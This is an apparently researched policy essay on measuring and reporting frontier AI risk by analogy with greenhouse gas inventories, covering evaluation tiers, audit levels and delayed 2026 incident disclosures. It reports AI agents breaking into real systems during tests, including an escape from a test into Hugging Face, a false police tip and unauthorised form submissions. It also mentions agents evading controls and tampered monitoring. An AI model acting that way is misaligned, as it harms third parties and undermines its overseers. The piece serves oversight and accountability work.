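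Reviewers of greenhouse gas inventories dispute the numbers, but they agree on what a tonne is. AI risk has no such shared unit, and this matters most near a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two teams had access to much of the same evidence but could not settle whether the models had crossed it.

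### Incidents per what?

Incidents look easiest to count because they have already happened, but governments would have to agree on what one incident is before anyone compares the counts. If a developer runs 50 copies of an agent and all 50 delete files because of the same fault, the developer could report one incident or 50.

They would also need a scale of severity, which neither the American guidance nor the EU's Code of Practice provides. The choice of scale can change which developer looks worse. Suppose that in one year a developer called Ash has 40 minor incidents and one severe one, while another called Birch has 10 minor and three severe. If a severe incident counts as ten minor ones, Ash scores 50 and Birch 40, so Ash looks worse. If it counts as a hundred, Ash scores 140 and Birch 310, so Birch does.

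Governments face a similar problem in choosing between 28 and 84 for methane, but physics determines the figure once they have chosen a period, whereas no measurement could establish how many deleted databases are as bad as a death.

Even a perfect count would mean little without a measure of use, because a popular product has more chances to go wrong. Suppose Ash and Birch both sell AI agents, and all their incidents are equally serious:

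| | Ash | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in a year | 30 | 12 |
| Tasks the agents carried out | 10 million | 1 million |
| Average length of a task | 5 minutes | 2 hours |
| Incidents per million tasks | 3 | 12 |
| Incidents per million hours of work | 36 | 6 |

Ash has more incidents than Birch in total and six times as many per hour, but Birch has four times as many per task. All three comparisons are correct. Incidents per hour might be the better measure for agents that work unattended for long stretches, and incidents per task for a chatbot that answers medical questions. Developers would have to publish usage figures alongside their incidents, and they may regard those figures as commercial secrets.

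Counts also depend on how hard people look. A developer that improves its monitoring will find more incidents, just as a better satellite finds more methane leaks, so its reported incident rate will rise even if its agents behave better. A regulator that ranked companies by this rate would penalize those that monitor more carefully.

The count will usually be zero for the most serious events, but that does not rule out a meaningful risk. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the highest rate still consistent with the record, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3 ÷ n. An agent that completes 100,000 tasks without a serious failure might still have three in every 100,000, which would mean 300 serious failures a year for a developer that runs ten million tasks annually.

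Measures of use matter for countries too. In The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the United Nations University argues that the UN's new panel needs a method it can repeat each year, because otherwise governments can't tell whether their policies work. She adds that exposure varies enormously between countries, and that countries with little AI face little risk from it. This is true of errors in everyday use but less true of cyberattacks, since an AI agent can break into a hospital in a country that has hardly adopted AI.

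Governments would therefore need a rule for which country's inventory should include an incident. When an OpenAI agent breached an Australian statistics portal, the incident could have gone into the American inventory, the Australian one or both. Climate inventories avoid double counting by assigning each tonne of emissions to one territory. A similar rule would work for AI incidents, but the developer's country and the victim's country would probably want different rules.

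### The case against a total

Some would conclude that an AI inventory is hopeless because risks can't be added up. Fournier-Tombs mentions an MIT database of 1,600 AI risks in seven domains, including discrimination, misinformation, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. Adding these together would require putting a price on each kind of harm, and countries would disagree about the prices in ways that no expert could resolve.

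Even with the prices settled, the total would be very uncertain. Suppose routine incidents cause 1,000 units of harm a year, give or take 20 per cent. A catastrophe would cause 10 million units, and experts put the chance of one this year between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The expected harm from a catastrophe is then between 100 and 10,000 units, and the total between 900 and 11,200. Perfect incident records would hardly narrow that range. Coal mines were also the main source of uncertainty in the invented country's inventory, but the government could install instruments in them, and no instrument can measure the chance of a catastrophe.

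AI risks also affect one another. Weak security at a developer matters more if the developer's model can help make a pathogen, because a thief would get that ability without the safeguards. By contrast, emissions from cattle don't become more harmful because a country also mines coal. A single total for AI risk would have to account for thousands of such combinations or ignore them.

A total would also let developers trade one risk against another, for example by claiming that fewer privacy complaints made up for a model that was better at hacking.

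### Separate ledgers

These are strong objections to a single number, but reporting doesn't depend on having one. Climate compilers record the tonnes of each gas before converting them to carbon dioxide equivalent, and an engineer who wants to fix leaks needs the methane figure, not the national total. Governments could keep separate accounts for compute, capabilities, incidents and use, and agree on a method for each without agreeing on their relative importance.

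Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose something like this for individual AI systems. Each system would have a standard, machine-readable file with sections on bias, energy use and the origin of its training data. The metrics would give regulators a shared vocabulary without imposing one definition of risk. They compare the file to a software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, which spread largely because the American government required it from its suppliers. A distilled model's entry would link to its parent model's entry, so readers could follow the chain and nobody would have to decide how much of the parent's energy use to add in.

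The proposal leaves out dangerous capabilities and incidents, where standard measures are hardest to agree on. Even for bias, Wasi and colleagues accept that no measure of fairness is universally correct. Developers would choose their measures from a range and document the choice, so two files could be complete and still hard to compare. Fixing that would take something like ARC Prize's practice, which gives everyone a common test and reports any better-suited test beside it.

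Officials already treat the subjects separately. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office told an advisory meeting in November 2026 about developments in capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The separate accounts would also be useful together, since the record of use supplies the denominator for the incident rate and the compute record helps identify the models that need testing.

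Governments would lose some useful tools without a total. They could not set an overall limit like Kyoto's assigned amounts, though they could still limit a single item, such as the compute used to train one model. They also could not run a key category analysis across the accounts, because that analysis identifies the categories that together make up 95 per cent of the total. People would have to decide without a formula whether to spend the next million on better hacking tests or better incident records, and they would have to defend that decision.

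Countries could use the notation keys from climate inventories. A country where nobody trains large models could enter "NO" (not occurring) for compute. If its hospitals use AI every day but no one has counted the failures, it would enter "NE" (not estimated) for incidents, so other governments wouldn't take the missing figure to mean there were no failures.

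## What could tiers of method for AI reports look like?

Compute, capabilities, incidents and use would each need a separate account with tiers of method, so that readers could tell a careful figure from a rough one. Compute is the easiest to grade, since a developer can estimate it from its chips or from the model's size and say which method it used. Capabilities and incidents are harder, but researchers have already published several scales for grading evidence about AI.

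### Scales that already exist

Outside testers can find out more about a model if they can see more of it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access:

- At Access Level 1, testers can question the model before release, including versions without safety training, and read the reasoning it writes before it answers. The developer gives them basic information, such as which topics it left out of the training data, and at least 20 working days.
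- At Access Level 2, they can also train the model further on their own data, see how likely it thought each possible next word was, and read how the developer ran its own tests.
- At Access Level 3, they can examine and alter the model's internal workings and read the developer's full test reports. They get more than 20 working days.

The levels are meant to define the "appropriate" access that the EU's Code of Practice calls for but leaves undefined. Charnock and colleagues suggest Level 1 for minor updates, Level 2 for big jumps in ability, and Level 3 when the decision to release depends on the results. They think developers could offer Level 2 now, but some have not met Level 1. Outside testers, for example, had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers given more access would also need enough time to use it.

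Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, grade audits of a whole company. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) show how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusions:

| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | The model's answers, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
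| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the model's internals, test logs, compute records and staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models and any process or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampered monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware samples and surprise inspections | Tricks that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

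The levels differ mainly in how much the auditors have to trust the company. At AAL-1, they accept most of its statements without checking them. At AAL-2, they rerun some of its tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. In January 2026, they judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. They intend AAL-4 for checking an agreement between the United States and China, so rival governments can't yet get the assurance they would probably want.

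A third scheme, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), grades written reports on tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each of 28 criteria. For example, it should give the number of questions, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and how human experts did on the same test. A developer can leave out dangerous details without losing points if it shows them to an independent body that vouches for them.

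STREAM measures how clearly a developer reports a test, so a badly designed test can still earn full marks. But missing details can change what a result means. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the criteria to three reports from spring 2025. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, the new model beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the others. (On one test, the experts had taken a harder version.)

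### A template with three tiers

A tier in a greenhouse gas inventory is a method for producing a figure. None of these scales provides such a method, but they supply most of the parts needed to build one. The template below is only an illustration, and no government or institute has proposed it.

| Tier | Capabilities | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Published tests, run by a set recipe | Cases already public, from news reports, court records and complaints |
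| 2 | The developer's own tests, with a record of its efforts to draw out the model's abilities | The developer's logs, searched by a set procedure |
| 3 | Independent testers with at least Access Level 2, who choose the tests | Logs that outsiders search and examine themselves |

The Tier 1 recipe would fix the tools, the number of attempts and the reasoning effort, since a model's score can vary widely with these choices. It would also require testers to report a range around each score. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the Canadian government, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its score on similar questions could plausibly fall between 74 and 89 per cent, so another model that gets 87 right may be no better.

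A Tier 1 result would usually be too low, because a simple recipe can miss an ability that a determined user would find. It could also be too high if the model saw the questions in training. The Canadian guide therefore advises testers to keep some questions unpublished.

At Tier 2, the developer would test the model without its safeguards, using the best tools and settings it could find, and report the work following something like the STREAM standard. It would then test the model again with the safeguards on and report both results. Inventory compilers do much the same with captured gas. *Time Series Consistency* (Witi, Romano et al., 2019) tells them to estimate the gas generated and the gas captured separately, instead of using a lower emission factor to account for the capture. Readers of an AI report need both results because someone who stole the model could remove the safeguards.

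A set procedure for searching logs would need to estimate how many incidents the search misses. Suppose a developer's agents ran 10 million sessions in a year. A search flags 2,000 of them, and staff read 500 of these and find 30 incidents, which implies about 120 in all 2,000. A developer that stopped there would report 120 incidents. If staff also read 10,000 sessions chosen at random from the rest and find one incident, that implies the search missed about 1,000, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 5,600.

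Tier 3 might need the records of more than one company. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, imagine an AI assistant at a financial advice firm that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. A regulator who sees only the assistant's answers can show that this happened but draw only weak conclusions about why. The firm has the logs, so it can check whether someone planted false information in the assistant's database. Only the company that built the model can check whether someone tampered with the model's training data.

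Some evidence, such as the exact text the model was working from, may also disappear quickly, and a model update can make it impossible to reproduce what happened. Companies would need to keep the right records before anything went wrong, whatever tier they later had to use.

### Which risks need the top tier?

Tier 3 takes too much time and expertise to use for everything. The table applies a key category analysis, with the usual 95 per cent threshold, to Cedar, an invented developer that recorded 1,000 incidents last year. It also marks the areas where a single event could meet California's definition of a catastrophe, for example by killing more than 50 people.

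| Risk area | Incidents | Running total (%) | Could one event be catastrophic? | Tier needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice | 610 | 61 | No | 2 |
| Agents damaging files or accounts | 240 | 85 | No | 2 |
| Privacy leaks | 110 | 96 | No | 2 |
| Help with scams | 30 | 99 | No | 1 |
| Cyberattacks | 9 | 99.9 | Yes | 3 |
| Agents evading controls | 1 | 100 | Yes | 3 |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | 0 | 100 | Yes | 3 |
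| Automation of AI research | 0 | 100 | Only by speeding up other risks | 2 |

By share of incidents alone, the key categories are harmful advice, damage by agents and privacy leaks. Cedar could then use published tests for everything else, including weapons, which would be absurd. Weighting each share by its uncertainty, as the IPCC prefers for emissions, wouldn't help because the weapons category has no incidents, and zero multiplied by any uncertainty is still zero.

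Cedar should therefore count an area as key if its harms are either common or potentially catastrophic. AI risks have no single unit of measurement, and this rule avoids having to decide how many privacy leaks equal one epidemic. Governments would only have to agree on which areas could produce a catastrophe. When harms are common, a careful search of the developer's own logs (Tier 2) should give a fair picture, because there are plenty of cases to learn from. Evidence about catastrophic harms has to come from testing what the model can do, since there may be no cases yet. Independent testers should do that work, because the developer has the most to lose from an alarming result.

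The last row is included for its trend, because climate compilers also count a source as key if it is changing fast. Cedar has had no incidents from AI that does AI research, but suppose the share of its research done by AI has doubled in a year.

Under the severity rule alone, every developer would have to do Tier 3 testing for weapons risks, even those with weak models. An easy test could exempt the weaker models. In a worked example, McCaslin and colleagues suppose that science undergraduates average 60 per cent on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scored lower would almost certainly lack expert skills, provided the testers had fixed the threshold in advance. A higher score would prove little on its own but would call for further testing.

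This exemption has the same weakness as the low default factor in the coal example, where a poor first estimate made the mines look too small to need a better one. A developer that tested its model half-heartedly could excuse itself from proper testing. Somebody else should run the screening test, using questions the developer hasn't seen. Buckley, Byrne and colleagues, in *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability*, suggest a way to do this cheaply. A regulator's computer sends questions to the developer's model and marks the answers, and the developer knows the purpose of the test but not its content.

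Key sources of greenhouse gases also get stricter checks and more regular data updates, according to Goodwin and colleagues. For Cedar, this could mean repeating the cyberattack tests after every major change to a model, while updating the scam figures once a year.

### How pessimistic should the defaults be?

Developers will have little reason to move beyond Tier 1 if it gives them a better result than careful testing would. Some Australian coal companies kept the default factor where it was low and took samples where it was high. An AI regulator could prevent this by adding a margin to every Tier 1 score, based on how much higher models score when testers make a serious effort.

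Suppose the regulator has both simple and thorough test results for ten models. Thorough testing raised their scores by 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 15, 18, 20, 25 and 40 points, or 16.8 on average. If the regulator adds that average to every Tier 1 score, six of the models would look less dangerous after thorough testing, so their developers would have a reason to pay for it. The other four, whose simple scores understate the danger most, would look worse, and their developers would probably stay at Tier 1. If the regulator adds 25 points instead, eight developers would gain from better testing, one would see no difference, and one would still benefit from the default.

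Climate compilers may not add a safety margin like this, because it would make the national total too high. An AI inventory has no such total, so a cautious default does less harm. The default could still make a country whose developers mostly use Tier 1 look more dangerous than it is, so reports should give the raw score next to the adjusted one.

Even a large margin would leave out the model with the 40-point gap, so the catastrophic areas still need compulsory Tier 3 testing.

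### What happens when a developer changes its test?

Witi and colleagues count any move to a different tier as a change of method, which calls for recalculating earlier years. AI reports need this rule at least as much. The security research group SecureBio has a test in which models troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. OpenAI used an early version with one right answer per question, and its models o1 and o3 both scored 59 per cent. When SecureBio later gave them its recommended version, in which a model has to find every correct answer, o1 scored 35 per cent and o3 scored 44 per cent.

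A developer that had used the easy version for o1 and the hard one for o3 could have reported a drop from 59 to 44, although the newer model was better. With the hard version for o1 and the easy one for o3, the score would have jumped from 35 to 59. Reed and colleagues point out that OpenAI named the version it used in its report but didn't explain how the choice might affect the result.

When climate compilers can't apply a new method to old years, they may work out a conversion from the years that have both estimates. This works only if the two methods' results stay in proportion. They don't in the OpenAI case, since the hard score is 59 per cent of the easy one for o1 and 75 per cent for o3. The easy test probably no longer distinguished between good models. A developer in this position should run the new test on its old models, or start a new series and mark the break clearly.

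Developers would have to keep old models available for testing. They would also need a rule against dropping back to a lower tier unless they could show that the risk was gone.

### What would other countries have to report?

Most countries have no frontier developer, so they would have no models to test. They could be required to report only incidents, at Tier 1, with help to reach Tier 2 if they want it. Their reports would still be useful, because a hospital in Kenya may discover a fault that never shows up in California.

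Under the Paris Agreement, a developing country decides for itself whether it needs flexibility. The same rule would be risky for AI, because a government could claim flexibility for the world's most capable model. Tying the full duties to what a country's companies are building, whatever the country's income, would be safer. Buckley and colleagues would give each AI system an identification number that every national register could share. A country that imports a model could then refer to the tests in the register of the model's home country instead of repeating them.

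### How often should reports come?

On the Paris schedule, AI reports would be badly out of date. The reports due at the end of 2026 need to cover emissions only through 2024, and the next are due at the end of 2028. If AI followed the same rules, a model released in January 2025 could go unreported for almost four years.

Reports tied to releases would arrive when readers need them, and the EU's Code already works largely this way. But they miss models that a developer uses only internally. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. The paper proposes that developers write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and it offers one format to satisfy the EU's Code and the laws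 of California and New York. But the developer would still have to decide what counts as substantial, and a reader who saw no report couldn't tell whether nothing had changed or the developer had decided not to file.

A fixed schedule makes a missing report obvious. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, combines a fixed schedule with reports triggered by events. It borrows from the rules for American public companies, which file accounts every quarter and announce major events in between. Large AI developers would tell the government every three months how far AI had automated their research, and would report any material change within four business days of discovering it.

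ARI would base these reports on figures that an inspector could check, such as the share of computing power that goes to AI working on its own and the share of the AI's output that a person reviews. Developers could add their own estimates, such as how many researchers' hours the AI had replaced, but only as a supplement. The filings would be confidential, and the government would publish a combined report each year. Developers could correct honest mistakes without penalty and could not be punished merely for a truthful disclosure. That would make it easier for them to admit a problem to the same government that writes the safety rules.

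ARI proposes the quarterly filings only for the automation of research, because it could speed up every other risk and advance faster than the government can review it. Filing that often would be excessive for matters that change more slowly. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching each check to how fast its subject changes, with a review of a company's management and safety culture every six or twelve months, a review for each new training run, release or incident, and automatic monitoring of how the model behaves in use. An audit's conclusion would lapse once the model had changed too much for it to apply.

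Governments could combine these filings into a yearly report to one another. The report would show whether capabilities and incidents were rising, but governments would need a separate, faster arrangement to warn one another of immediate danger.

### Stale tests, box-ticking and cost

Fixed methods are likely to go out of date. The IPCC's default factors for coal have lasted since 1996, but an AI test can become useless within a year or two as models improve. Buckley and colleagues would keep a catalogue of standard measures with numbered versions. Wasi and colleagues also want standards in separate modules, so that officials can replace one part without reopening the rest. The lasting rules would cover how to run and report a test, and a technical body would replace the tests. This is a good solution, but someone would have to run the old models on each new test.

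Box-ticking is harder to prevent. The Canadian guide warns that rigid templates can encourage gaming. McCaslin and colleagues tried to write questions that a developer can't answer with empty phrases. For example, they replaced the vague question "Does it describe how the test was developed?" with several specific ones, including whether the report gives the question-writers' experience in the field. But a developer can still answer every question well about a test that was too easy. The template relies on Tier 3 to catch this, since independent testers would choose their own tests. Protection is much weaker in areas that stay at Tier 1 or 2.

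The cost looks manageable for large companies. ARI's plan would cover only developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ calculations and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. An audit at AAL-2 would cost such a company about 1 per cent of that spending. For a firm with a yearly budget of $5 million, even AAL-1 would take 6 to 12 per cent of its budget. Wasi and colleagues warn that expensive standards can become trade barriers that protect big companies and shut out firms from poorer countries. That is a strong reason to exempt small developers from the higher tiers, though the threshold would need regular review as training becomes more efficient.

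Skilled testers may be scarcer than money. Suppose five developers each release four major models a year, and each model needs independent tests in three areas that take 20 working days each. That is 1,200 team-days a year, enough work for about five full-time teams. But five teams may not be enough, because a virologist can't stand in for a hacking expert, and several developers may release models in the same month. Developers would also have to wait for the results, and if they kept changing the model during those 20 days, the findings might not apply to the version they released.

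## How have AI reports been late, selective or incomplete?

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' computer systems while the companies were testing the models. Few laws clearly required the companies to tell anyone, so public knowledge of these incidents depends largely on what the companies noticed and chose to publish.

### Months before anyone knew

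| Case | Event | Company found out | Public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Late September |
| Anthropic, false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October |
| Anthropic, breach during a cybersecurity test | January | August | 9 September |
| Google, three companies' systems | May | Late July | 18 September |

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of a public model. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. OpenAI told Australia on 10 September, 29 days later.

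Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later and took until 15 September to confirm the weakness. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after OpenAI's email, so the government was responsible for some of the delay.

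Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to report the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its internal investigation first, but admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. It apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its explanation is plausible, but Services Australia needed an early warning more than a complete account, because somebody else could have found the weakness in its server during those 29 days. OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

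Anthropic was late to report a false police tip mostly because it did not notice the tip. One of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It filled in the tip form, writing that it might have information about a case. The model's instructions forbade it to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid sending forms. Anthropic found the tip after 72 days and told the police nine days later, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. Their system had marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it, and they learned of it only when Anthropic told them.

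Even a deliberate search can miss incidents. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which a model had broken into real organisations' systems. The scan left out a batch of transcripts that contained a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic came across that batch in August while gathering material for METR, which was investigating the incidents. Anthropic says further analysis found no others as serious.

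### What the companies and the law left out

Google's incidents came from an exercise that the testing firm Irregular ran for it. Gemini's task was to retrieve information from a fictional company inside a closed test environment. But the fictional company shared its name with a real one, and someone had left the internet connection on by mistake. Gemini got into three real companies' systems. Irregular says it notified the developers concerned in late July, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Google confirmed the incidents publicly on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about them.

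Google said it had not disclosed the incidents because they were not examples of "misalignment", according to press reports cited in Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026). It called the episode a case of mistaken identity and said the model stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company. That distinction is reasonable for an engineer deciding how to retrain a model, but it matters much less to the three companies, which Google says it contacted. OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed similar incidents from the same kind of test, so Google could have published its own without waiting for a reporter.

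Legal definitions also excluded the year's best-known case from mandatory reporting in California. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July and broke into Hugging Face, but state officials said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold. OpenAI published a technical report anyway and let METR investigate.

OpenAI did notify the European Union's AI Office. The office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies requests for information on security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Euronews, which broke the story, called it the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers such incidents, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 6 December the European Commission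 was still assessing the companies' replies. Formal proceedings could begin this month, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

A second OpenAI incident shows how far reporting depends on the company's own judgement. The AI Office knew about an event involving RubyGems, a public library of software, and was in contact with OpenAI, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the Office had received no formal incident report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* ("OpenAI did not report a security incident") presents this as a failure to follow the rules, though it acknowledges that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

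The AI Office's requests also give companies a reason not to volunteer documents. They went to two companies that had volunteered them, and reports about the requests do not mention Google, which had kept its incidents out of public view until September. The breaches differed in seriousness, so this may be a coincidence, but a company lawyer deciding next year whether to volunteer documents will probably notice it.

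Some events fall below every legal threshold and still seem worth recording. Between May and August, an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's real website. The department processed none of them. Hoefer argues that this looks much like a control incident under the American government's voluntary guidance. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates the cases in its October report as much less severe than the earlier break-ins. Anthropic told the White House and each agency involved. The published report does not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but readers have to take the company's severity rating on trust.

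### The best of many tries

Companies can also mislead by choosing which test results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking, users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and these votes determine each model's score. A 20-point lead means users should prefer the higher-ranked model in about 53 per cent of comparisons.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues analysed about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that a few large companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

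Some of the advantage is luck. Suppose a company submits 27 identical copies of a model, and each copy's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will on average be about 20 points above the model's true score, and the company can publish it without falsifying any number. A rival that submits one copy will on average get its true score.

The ranking's operators replied that any developer could submit several versions. They have a point, since a company that tries 27 versions and releases the best one also gives its customers a better model. Votes collected after the release should also reduce the effect of luck on the score. But the version of Llama 4 that scored so well was tuned for conversation and differed from the one Meta let the public download. Several of the researchers also had an interest in the matter, because they worked at Cohere, a smaller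 developer that competes on the ranking.

An Australian mine could gain the same advantage by drilling 27 sets of boreholes and submitting the set with the least gas. In tests of dangerous abilities, an AI developer could likewise test many versions and report the lowest score. Readers could correct for this selection only if developers reported how many versions they tested and how many times.

Developers have also become less open in general, according to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers led from Stanford University publish. They give each company one point for each of 100 pieces of information that it discloses, such as where its training data came from, how much computing power it used and how it monitors use of the model. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 40 points, down from 58 the year before:

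| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Writer | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| Amazon | 39 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| Mistral | 18 |
| Midjourney | 14 |
| xAI | 14 |

The index's fall from 58 to 40 overstates the decline, because the researchers also changed the questions and the group of companies. Climate compilers would have recalculated the earlier years. Still, the ranking suggests that the companies with the most capable models are not the most open. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may want this information before they buy. The index measures disclosure, so a company can score a point for clearly describing a poor practice.

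### What the incident databases miss

Researchers counting AI incidents must rely mostly on press reports. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects published reports that members of the public submit, and its editors group those about the same event. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56 per cent more than in 2023. Nobody can tell from these figures how much of the rise came from worse behaviour, heavier use of AI or greater interest from journalists.

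A database of this kind is least complete for the most recent months. At the end of August 2026, it could not have included Anthropic's January breach, Google's three in May or OpenAI's in June, because none was public. By mid-October the press had reported all of them. Anyone who compared spring 2026 with spring 2025 that August would have undercounted the 2026 breaches.

Victims do not always know that an AI was involved. Philadelphia's police had the false tip in their records but had no reason to think that a model had written it. Newspapers are more likely to cover a famous company's mistake than a similar one at a small firm, and events that a safeguard stopped seldom make the news. GovAI, an AI governance think tank, notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, hacked firms and government testers.

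Comparing two lists can give a rough idea of how much both are missing. Suppose a press database contains 60 incidents, the companies' own reports contain 40, and 12 are on both lists. The press caught 12 of the companies' 40, or 30 per cent. If it catches 30 per cent of all incidents, there were:

60 ÷ 0.3 = 200 incidents

The two lists together name only 88 of these. The method assumes that the lists are independent, but they aren't, because journalists write about what companies publish. If that raised the overlap from 12 to 30, the estimate would drop to 80 even though the number of incidents hadn't changed, so the method's estimate is probably too low. Confidential reports from companies to a regulator would be more useful, because the regulator could compare them with press coverage.

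### Four causes

| Cause | Example in AI | Nearest climate case |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow definitions | California's threshold and the Hugging Face breach | Forests that count as managed |
| Weak detection | The batch of transcripts Anthropic missed | Faulty equipment at American gas sites |
| Commercial interest | Private versions on Chatbot Arena | Open-cut coal mines in Australia |
| Legal fear | Caution about what a candid report would reveal | None close under the Paris Agreement |

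Definitions are a bigger problem in AI reporting than in climate reporting. Governments and scientists count managed forests differently, and their emissions totals differ by billions of tonnes, but both publish a figure, so readers can calculate the difference. An AI incident below the reporting threshold may leave no public record.

Weak detection causes similar gaps in AI and climate reporting. Anthropic missed an incident because its search left out a batch of files, much as the American gas inventory missed the few sites that leaked heavily. Scientists found those leaks from outside, but nobody outside Anthropic could have scanned its transcripts without permission. Victims sometimes have their own evidence, though Services Australia appears not to have noticed the intrusion until OpenAI emailed it.

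Commercial motives are harder to prove. Among the late reports, Google's looks most like gaming. The company had a choice and avoided some bad publicity, and its explanation relies on a definition that its rivals did not use as a reason to stay silent. But it contacted the companies whose systems its model had entered, which is evidence against a plan to conceal the incident. OpenAI told Australia unprompted, and most of Anthropic's delay came before it knew of the incident. None of this shows that any company deliberately hid an incident.

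The evidence that legal fears delayed reports is the weakest, because none of the companies gave them as a reason. Such fears would be reasonable, since a candid report can help anyone suing the company that wrote it, and one advocacy group has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Climate officials seldom face this problem under the Paris Agreement. The nearest parallel is the suspension of governments from Kyoto's carbon market, but they were suspended for faults in methods they already had to disclose, not for secret events.

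### GovAI's seven recommendations

On 18 September, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, proposed seven changes to the American state laws and the EU's rules:

1. Make reporting compulsory for near misses as well as incidents.
2. Cover models in training, in tests and in internal use. All the breaches described here happened at those stages.
3. Require an independent investigation when an incident or near miss is serious enough. The EU's rules do not require one.
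4. Make it easier to trace an agent's actions to the agent and the company running it. The Philadelphia police could then have known who had sent the tip.
5. Specify which records developers must keep. OpenAI and Anthropic found old incidents only because they still had the records of old runs.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours, meaning legal protection for companies that report.
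7. Require developers to plan how they will fix a failure, check that they have done it and share the lessons across the industry.

The last proposal might have helped most with the cyber tests. According to Irregular, the security problems behind Google's incidents also led to incidents involving other companies' models. If the first company to find such a problem had to tell the others promptly, they could check their own tests within days.

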